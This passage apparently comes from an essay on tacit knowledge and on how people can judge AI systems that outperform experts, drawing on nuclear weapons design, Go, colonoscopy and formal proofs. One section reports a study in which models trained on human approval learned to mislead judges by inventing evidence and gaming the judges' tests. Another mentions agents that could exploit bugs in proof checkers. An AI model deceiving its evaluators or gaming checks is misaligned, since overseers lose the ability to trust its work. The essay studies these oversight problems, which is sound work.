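The interviewees were recalling events from about thirty years earlier, and many had reasons to exaggerate the importance of testing. MacKenzie acknowledges that some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a test ban and that some may have come from an elite defending its own jobs. The study also concerns designers' ability to do the work, and nobody tested people who could only talk about it. The study is better evidence of how a practice language might become distorted than of how quickly this would happen.

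Attempts to copy the first American bombs show how much designers can recover from documents. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the United States was about to test. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their study, report that Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

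Mackenzie and Spinardi think these delays show how much tacit knowledge the work requires. But the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and Britain was slow even though it had people who had learned the work in person. The delays may therefore have had as much to do with industry as with tacit knowledge. Both countries' first tests succeeded, so good physicists with a description of the bomb eventually worked out the rest.

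MacKenzie suggests that weapons designers' tacit knowledge might vanish after a gap of about two generations, and that later designers would have to reinvent much of the work. He also gives reasons not to overstate this loss, one being that people in neighbouring fields have some of the same knowledge. Designers of nuclear reactors, for example, also study how neutrons behave in uranium and plutonium. Part of the weapons designers' language could therefore survive among people who still practise something similar.

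Flint knapping, the craft of shaping stone tools by striking off flakes, involves a much longer gap. Industrial societies lost the craft long ago, but some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skills of Stone Age knappers. They can compare their tools with ancient ones, but a good match shows only that their method works. MacKenzie points out that there are limits to how far anyone can tell whether ancient knappers worked in the same way. The archaeologists can develop their own practice language because they now do the work, but they cannot know how closely it resembles that of Stone Age knappers.

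The weapons laboratories could test whether judgement decays, because they have records of past explosions and already check each new code against them. They could ask designers trained since testing stopped to predict the results of old tests they had not studied, then compare these predictions with those designers made at the time. They could also ask the same of people who knew the field only through talk. But good predictions about old bombs would not guarantee sound judgement about a new design.

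### Go and chess players after AI surpassed them

People still play Go, although AI programs have beaten the best human players since AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong AI program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the AI's choice. This required simulating 58 billion game patterns, according to the researchers' account in City University of Hong Kong's *Unleashing human potential*. After AlphaGo appeared, professionals made significantly better moves and more moves that nobody had played before.

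The paper's abstract says only that AI "may have improved" human decisions, since the study could not compare these professionals with similar ones who had never seen AI play. The measure also favours players who copy AI. A professional who memorised the openings a program plays most often would score higher without understanding why those openings were good. The study therefore shows that the practice of Go survived and, by an AI's standards, improved, but it does not show whether players can explain their better moves.

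Explanations are especially hard to get from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and cannot talk. Collins has written that one kind of dog, a pointer, can learn nothing about the world of another, a foxhound, because dogs have no language to connect their specialities. Human players likewise share no language with AlphaZero, although they can watch its games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to get around this by extracting chess concepts from the program's neural network. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and the researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a particular weighting of those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. They looked for a set of weights *v* that met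 this condition at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the network's list of numbers at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) is the list at the same step of the worse line. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The preferred line therefore always has at least as much of whatever *v* measures. Many sets of weights could meet this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to make most weights zero.

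The researchers kept only those AlphaZero concepts that helped another AI program learn faster and seemed to be missing from human games. They then showed chess positions illustrating each concept to four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters seemed better at finding the moves it would choose in positions that used the same concepts.

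In one of the positions, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four players are too few to show how well the method works in general. They may also have done better after the lesson simply because they had become used to this kind of puzzle. Still, their improvement is a promising sign that people can learn from a machine that plays better than they do.

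Schut and colleagues taught with examples because they found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying. They relied on the grandmasters to see what the positions had in common. A commentator who understood chess mainly through talk would probably have learned much less from the same positions, but might learn from a grandmaster who could put the concepts into words. If so, people who know a game only through talk still need human players, even when the best player is a machine.

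### Loss of skill among people who work with AI

Practitioners can keep a language alive only if they keep their skills, and people who rely on AI may lose theirs. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, identified only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland, with direct evidence that doctors perform worse unassisted after working with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in Norway that found no such decline.

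| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unassisted procedures compared | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Comparison | Three months before and after clinics introduced AI | Before doctors used AI and after they stopped |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |

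The Polish result could partly reflect changes in the patients or the season, because the study was not randomised and covered only six months. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

In Norway, neither group's detection rate changed significantly. The rise among less experienced doctors almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did very few procedures in the last phase. But the trial does not rule out a loss of skill, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

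The Polish clinics were still using AI when the researchers measured doctors' unassisted performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may pay less attention when they are used to having AI available, then recover once they know it is gone, but neither study tested this explanation.

Both studies measured what doctors found but not how well they could discuss their work. A doctor who had begun to miss polyps might still describe them as well as ever. If so, someone learning by talking with the doctor would not notice the decline, and the doctor might not either.

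### When only machines do the work

Humans still do mathematics, but by late 2026 AI systems had solved problems that human specialists could not. Collins and Thorne point out that new science usually starts in conversation. When an AI system produces a proof, however, the written argument can come first, and specialists discuss it afterwards.

Specialists can come to understand such a proof well enough to explain it to others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved Claude's algorithm for 3SUM, which would have been hard for people who had only checked each step. But both were experienced researchers who had tried similar methods, so their success does not show that someone who had never done research could learn as much by talking to Claude.

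If machines took over most mathematical research, fewer people would gain that experience, and there would be fewer specialists to explain what machines discover.

An AI system that could explain its own work might replace human practitioners as teachers of interactional expertise. It could talk to a learner for thousands of hours and correct every misused term, while human specialists have limited time for outsiders. Collins and Evans test understanding through conversation, so they cannot object merely because the learner never did the work.

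One could object that a single AI system is not a community. Collins learned about noise in LIGO's detectors from people who disagreed about it, so he could tell which doubts insiders took seriously. A learner who talks to one AI system, or to many copies of it, may hear only one point of view. Several systems with different training could disagree somewhat, as long as they had done the work and were not just summarising the same papers.

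It also matters whether machines themselves use the language they teach. Human specialists develop a practice language because they have to coordinate their work. If AI systems also coordinated in ordinary language, a person could follow their discussions much as Collins followed physicists' discussions at conferences. If they used ordinary language only to explain their work to people, those explanations would be more like popular science books, which a person could know thoroughly and still have only popular understanding.

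Collins and Thorne identify another possible source of distortion, which they call overshadowing. A familiar discussion can so dominate a language model's training that the model overlooks a small change that makes the usual answer wrong. Similarly, a model explaining a new method might start describing a better-known one instead. Their evidence comes from puzzles they gave to older models, so it gives learners a reason to watch for this mistake but doesn't establish how often current systems make it.

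### How a learner might detect a distorted explanation

Without human practitioners, a learner could still test a machine's explanation by using it, for example to predict a chess program's moves in new positions. Researchers could also give one group of learners the machine's explanation and another group a plausible but false one, then set both groups the same new problems. If the first group did no better, the machine's explanation would have taught them nothing useful. Schut and colleagues used a similar check when they kept only concepts that helped another AI program learn.

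But a bad explanation can lead to correct predictions. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their codes sometimes predicted a bomb's energy correctly when nobody knew why. One designer pointed out that most measurements give only the combined result of everything that happens during an explosion. Several models can match that result, and one may be completely wrong about a bomb that works under other conditions. A learner should therefore look for cases in which two explanations predict different results.

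People can learn to judge a machine's work from its results only if they can see those results for themselves. They can watch who wins a chess game, but they may have to wait years to find out whether a machine's research plan was sensible. If they have to ask the same machine how the plan turned out, its answer may contain the mistake they are trying to find.

### How many human practitioners might be enough

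Nobody has measured how many practitioners a field needs to keep its language alive. Scientific specialties can be very small, since the core-set in a dispute often contains only about a dozen people. In the late 1980s, one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees counted about fifty good nuclear weapons designers in the United States, and another counted about seventy. Much larger organisations supported these designers, so the figures do not show that fifty people could sustain such a field by themselves.

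Small fields are also vulnerable to gaps in recruitment. Suppose a field has 50 fully trained practitioners, training takes ten years, and people then work for 30 years. If their ages are evenly spread, the field has to train five people every three years to replace those who retire. If it recruits nobody for ten years, the number of practitioners will not fall at first, because people already in training will keep qualifying. Over the following ten years nobody will qualify, and the number will fall to about 33. Once people notice the shortage, any replacements they recruit will need ten years of training.

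Whether practitioners still find out when they are wrong also matters more than how many of them there are. The weapons laboratories still employed designers during the break in testing, but the designers had lost their main check on the codes. A field would need enough people in each specialty to challenge one another, and they would have to do some of the work without AI and see the results.

Preserving skills by practising without AI requires little sacrifice in chess, because people like playing one another, but in medicine it could harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of procedures with AI, compared with 31.9% before they used it. If a hospital made them work without AI to preserve their skills, they might therefore miss polyps that AI would have helped them find.

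## Which ways of judging experts would still work on AI that outperforms every practitioner

Even a field that keeps enough human practitioners may come to use an AI system that gets better results on average than any of them in one kind of work, such as proving theorems or planning experiments. People would then have to decide when to rely on the system, but Collins and Evans designed their table for judging human experts.

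An AI that outperforms every practitioner may still be worse than a child at other kinds of work, and it may explain itself badly. Because it is better only on average, it can also get a problem wrong that a person would get right.

Nobody can know that an AI outperforms every practitioner without comparing their results, for example by counting the problems each has solved. So people with good grounds for believing this must have some way to tell good results from bad ones. If nobody can score the results, people who believe it are relying on someone's word.

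Track record is more useful for judging AI than for judging human experts, who seldom have one in a new field. A developer can give an AI system far more test problems than a person could attempt in a career. But the record is good evidence only if it comes from the same version of the system and from similar work. A system's success on problems with known answers may be a poor guide to how it will do on problems that nobody has solved.

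### Where people still know more

Downward discrimination requires a judge who understands more than the person or system being judged, so by definition it cannot work on AI that is ahead of everyone. A specialist can still help find individual mistakes.

Suppose an AI system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a specialist answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

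Proportion of disagreement = (0.95 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.90) = 0.14

The specialist is right in about a third of these disagreements (0.045 ÷ 0.14), and so should not overrule the system without further evidence. But the disagreements include 90% of the system's mistakes, so they are a good place to look for errors. Checking disagreements becomes less practical as the system improves. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, the specialist is wrong in 111 of every 112 disagreements.

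*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court files, shows that people can catch the mistakes of a system that outperforms them. Default judgments are rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers without help did worse than an AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked. Reviewers who saw the assistant's recommendations caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some that unassisted reviewers had avoided. Overall, they did better than the assistant alone on most requirements.

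*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports less encouraging results. On 122 low-confidence questions, people who saw a model's two candidate answers did 17.4 percentage points better than people without help when the model was right. When the model was wrong, they did 5.3 points better, which could be due to chance, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

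People are still clearly better than AI at some visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

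Other tests found similar weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight original models failed the same 16% of 2,876 visual questions on all three tries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was added later, took sole first place in only 11 of 21 visual abilities. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared models with and without software that lets them work through a task in many steps. With the software, they misread which way something was facing 93 times, down from 117 without it. But they mistook overlap in a flat picture for alignment in depth 101 times with the software and 102 times without it.

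Anyone who can count mugs can check an AI's answer about how many there are, but this reveals little about its proofs. Kelly and colleagues based their questions on ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so the results show that such weaknesses exist, but not how common they are in other work. When a person fails at an easy task, it often suggests that they would also fail at a harder one of the same kind. That inference is unsafe for AI systems, which have failed at counting and succeeded at research mathematics.

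The visual mistakes would matter in research that depends on reading scans, graphs or photographs of equipment. The exam also suggests a check that people can use on work beyond their own ability. If a system gives conflicting answers to two versions of the same question, a person can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which. Consistent answers don't show that the system is right, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

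### Experts' ratings of AI research ideas

Technical connoisseurship, or judging work without being able to produce it, works only if the features connoisseurs look for indicate real quality. Two studies of research ideas suggest that these features can mislead connoisseurs when an AI system writes the proposal.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one research idea each. They compared these with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

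The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas. Most came up with one on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also hardly agreed with one another. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 other researchers each carry out one idea from the first study. They assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper, which reviewers again scored without knowing where the idea came from.

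| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended up lower, but there were so few projects that this difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore much better evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI's proposals than that people had better ideas.

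One reason is that reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work. In the first study, their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). Some AI ideas also included studies with human participants, which the researchers later replaced with cheaper automatic tests. Si and colleagues excluded the six affected ideas and still found a larger fall in scores for the AI ideas.

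The reviewers had relevant expertise, since they were researchers in the field and 24 of the original 79 had also written ideas for the study. The problem is more likely that they had learned to judge proposals written by people. A researcher who describes an experiment in convincing detail has often thought about whether it will work, so the detail is a sign of promise, but a language model can write the same detail without that thought.

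Both studies covered only new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far from outperforming every researcher. In TasteVal, newer models have chosen experiments more efficiently than experts, so their proposals may deserve higher scores. But a reviewer who sees only the proposals could have trouble telling a system with good ideas from one that only writes good descriptions.

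### How training on approval can mislead judges

Developers can make this problem worse by training a model to win people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the first model can learn to produce wrong answers of that kind.

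*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this in two small models. One answered questions about long passages, and human judges had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other wrote programs, which judges had ten minutes to check. Its training rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because people checked programs in roughly that way.

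Training raised the judges' approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points and of the answers by 6 to 9.4 points, depending on the reward, but barely changed the models' accuracy. After one kind of training, judges accepted 65.1% of wrong answers to the reading questions, up from 41.0% before. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. The question-answering model learned to invent evidence or cite only the evidence that supported its answer. The programming model learned to write programs that passed the judges' tests but failed others, and it made its programs harder to read.

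These were weak models by current standards, and the judges would probably have caught more mistakes with more time. Developers now also reward answers that a computer has checked, which removes the incentive to impress people on work that can be checked this way. On other work, the problem could be worse with a superhuman system, because judges who understand less will reward more mistakes. A clear argument might help people judge an answer until developers start rewarding models for arguing clearly.

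### Using one AI system to judge another

AI critics can make people better judges by pointing out mistakes they would have missed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges became more accurate after following a debate, which changed far more of their beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Advice from one side made them more confident but no more accurate. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges weaker than the debaters, and some became less accurate.

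Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger model's work. The stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, then argued for its solution. In some trials, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of the five model pairings tested and made no difference in the other two.

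In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic could name an input that would make a program fail. Working through that input was easier for the judge than assessing the whole program, and did not require the ability to write a better one. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to accept the critic's opinion on trust and checked less than it had without a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits Goldman's account of novices who listen to experts argue.

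A critic does not always need to be better than the system it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of problems from two years of a mathematics competition criticised the answers of a model that solved 71.67%. After revising its answers, the stronger model solved 75%. The competition sets 30 problems a year, so the stronger model solved only two more problems, which could be luck.

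People who use an AI critic because they cannot judge the work themselves also need a reason to trust the critic. Elasky and colleagues had the right answers, so they could tell which critics helped. At the frontier nobody has those answers, and people who ask a third AI system to judge the critic need a reason to trust that system too.

People also can't settle the matter by asking many systems and counting votes. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) describes a question about space and physics that nine of ten models got wrong. Six of the nine gave the same wrong answer, which didn't account for a change the question had introduced. Their agreement probably reflected one shared weakness rather than six independent opinions. A chain of AI judges therefore has to end in something people have other reasons to trust.

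### How people checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers such an end point. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, which Alpöge had produced with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Nobody could read that much, but one day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

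The checkers followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined the statement in Mathlib.
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
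3. Does the code prove that statement and not a slightly different one? Two independent tools compared the statements and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the complete proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland used Claude Code, an AI agent from the company whose model helped find the proof. This would be a serious weakness if people had to rely on the agent's opinion, but anyone can rerun the programs.

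The programs could contain mistakes too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do this without being asked. Breitner responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

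According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the proof checker con-leche and the proof about it, under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official checker confirmed that proof. People who rely on con-leche therefore still have to trust the official checker, the set theory the proof assumes, and the software that turns con-leche into a working program. To guard against faults in that software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, where the same fault is unlikely to occur. Checkers built separately in this way are more independent than several AI models that may share a blind spot.

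The first of Buzzard's questions still needed human judgement. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was well suited to this because Loeffler and Stoll had published their work on it, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge could not have tailored the statement to fit the proof.

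Mistakes in a formal statement can be easy to miss. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's last theorem in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would come to light because the statement could have no valid proof. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. If someone added a condition that no numbers can meet, the theorem would be trivially true and every checker would accept its proof.

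For some theorems, checking the statement is itself a large task. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result.

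Checking a statement takes much less ability than finding a proof, so this way of judging can work on AI that outperforms every mathematician. But it settles only whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians would have to understand the proof's ideas to decide whether they are deep or useful for other problems, and nobody yet understood the proof when KIberblick reported on the checks.

### How cryptographers assessed an AI's attack

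Later that month, a group of cryptographers had to judge what an AI's result meant in practice. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and designers chose these problems to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, the kind used in two current US standards. It shared its results with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, and the group published its assessment two weeks later.

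CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, leaving out some smaller factors, as:

Running time = *n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

Here *n* is the size of each structured component, *k* is the number of components, and poly(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected, which is bad for the standards' long-term security.

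The formula alone does not show whether the standards are safe now. The standards use *n* = 256, so if the exponent were just log₂ 256 = 8, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which is worryingly few for cryptography. But the exponent also contains poly(*k*), which makes the actual number of steps vastly higher. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Its members used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how many operations it would need.

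A proof checker can confirm how fast the running time grows, but nobody can check CIRG's advice to governments and companies line by line. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon and could not say whether the improvements would threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break existing systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended using the highest practical security level and developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

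CIRG also had to take Anthropic's word for some of the evidence. The company said it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. A failed search is reassuring only if the AI searched hard and the company reported the outcome honestly, so CIRG asked AI developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put in. Even experts who can follow the mathematics have to make a social judgement about the developer.

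### What managers of people can apply to AI

Referred expertise might help someone who has managed people to manage AI systems. Some habits should carry over, such as asking for a test before believing a claim and getting a second opinion from someone who did not do the work. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' study benefited from a critic only when they had the habit of asking for a test.

Managers who check on people when they take unusually long could usefully do the same with an AI agent. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports that Claude Code, running one model, took a median of 81 steps on tasks it got wrong and 67 on tasks it got right. With another model, the medians were 65 and 54. But difficult tasks also take longer, and the difference is too small to show that any particular answer is wrong.

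Other experience with people could mislead a manager judging AI. A person who solves very hard problems can usually handle easy ones in the same subject, but *Humanity's First Exam* shows that AI systems can be unreliable at simple tasks. A manager who wants ten opinions can ask ten people, but ten copies of one model may make the same mistake. In Collins and colleagues' example of referred discrimination, a scientist insists that everyone else's ideas will fail. The example depends on motives such as pride and ambition, which a manager has much less reason to read into a model's confident tone.

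Managers sometimes ask staff for their own views before telling them what others think, but this approach has a drawback with AI. In the study of 122 questions, some people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They did not show the same tendency to follow the model, but when the model was right, they did 25.1 percentage points worse than people who saw its answers.

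Researchers could test how much management experience helps by giving experienced managers and others with similar technical knowledge the same AI reports, some of them wrong, and comparing how well each group identifies the wrong ones.

### Judging the system's manner, reputation and developer

Ubiquitous discrimination often begins with how a person speaks and behaves. This is weak evidence even with people, though someone who is lying or unsure may hesitate. A model's manner lacks even this value because developers shape it through training, and a model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges also became more confident in their wrong verdicts after the models were trained.

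Reputation and credentials remain useful but become harder to interpret. A scientist's reputation belongs to one person, but a model's may come from an earlier version that behaved differently. A model's credentials are its scores on standard tests, and Kelly and colleagues show how these scores can mislead. A model that gets 97% of questions right on one try may look ready for work that needs the right answer every time, even though it got 3% wrong.

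People can still ask who benefits if they trust a system. The developer earns money from that trust, controls the training, and chooses which results to publish, so an outsider has reason to ask what a published result leaves out. For example, OpenAI never claimed that all its Lean code proved the main theorems of its papers, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

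Rival developers have a commercial reason to expose false claims, so their silence can be evidence that a claim is true, as Soviet silence was evidence that the Moon landings happened. This is true only if they can examine the work. Alpöge published the whole proof, so anyone could look for a flaw. Rivals cannot inspect an unreleased system, though they can search for an attack that another company says it failed to find.

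Local discrimination would also still partly work. Like Sellafield's neighbours, people who use a system every day can compare its claims with what happened. They may learn that it estimates cost reliably but time poorly. But a new version may make their experience out of date. Users will also never learn about mistakes that nobody discovers, which could be the most serious ones if the system is better than everyone who might check it.

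Sociological discrimination becomes harder if researchers use the same few models to write and review papers. The number of papers supporting a claim is then weaker evidence that anyone examined the claim independently.

The table sets out how each way of judging would fare for the work at which the AI system is best.

| Outcome | Way of judging | What it needs | Why it survives, weakens or fails |
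|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Checking the work directly | A correct question and a check simpler than the work | People confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody yet understood |
| Survives | Track record | Visible results from the same version on similar work | Developers can test a system on many problems, but results may not carry over to new kinds of work |
| Survives | Ubiquitous discrimination, applied to the developer | Knowledge of who gains from trust | Companies still have incentives, and rivals may expose false claims |
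| Weakens | Local discrimination | Long experience and visible results | New versions make experience out of date, and some mistakes stay hidden |
| Weakens | Technical connoisseurship | Features that go with real quality | AI can produce the features without the quality |
| Weakens | Referred expertise | Similarity between the old work and the new | Habits of testing carry over better than a feel for people |
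| Weakens | Domain-specific discrimination and credentials | A reputation or test score that predicts performance | Models change quickly, and high scores can hide unreliability |
| Weakens | Sociological discrimination | A community that examines claims independently | Many apparent supporters may have relied on the same model |
| Weakens | Asking another AI system | A good critic whose claims people can check | Different systems can share mistakes, and someone has to judge the last judge |
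| Fails | Downward discrimination | A judge who knows more than the system | No person does, though people can still catch some individual mistakes |
| Fails | Ubiquitous discrimination, applied to the system's manner | A manner that changes when the speaker is wrong | A model can be equally fluent when it is right and when it is wrong |
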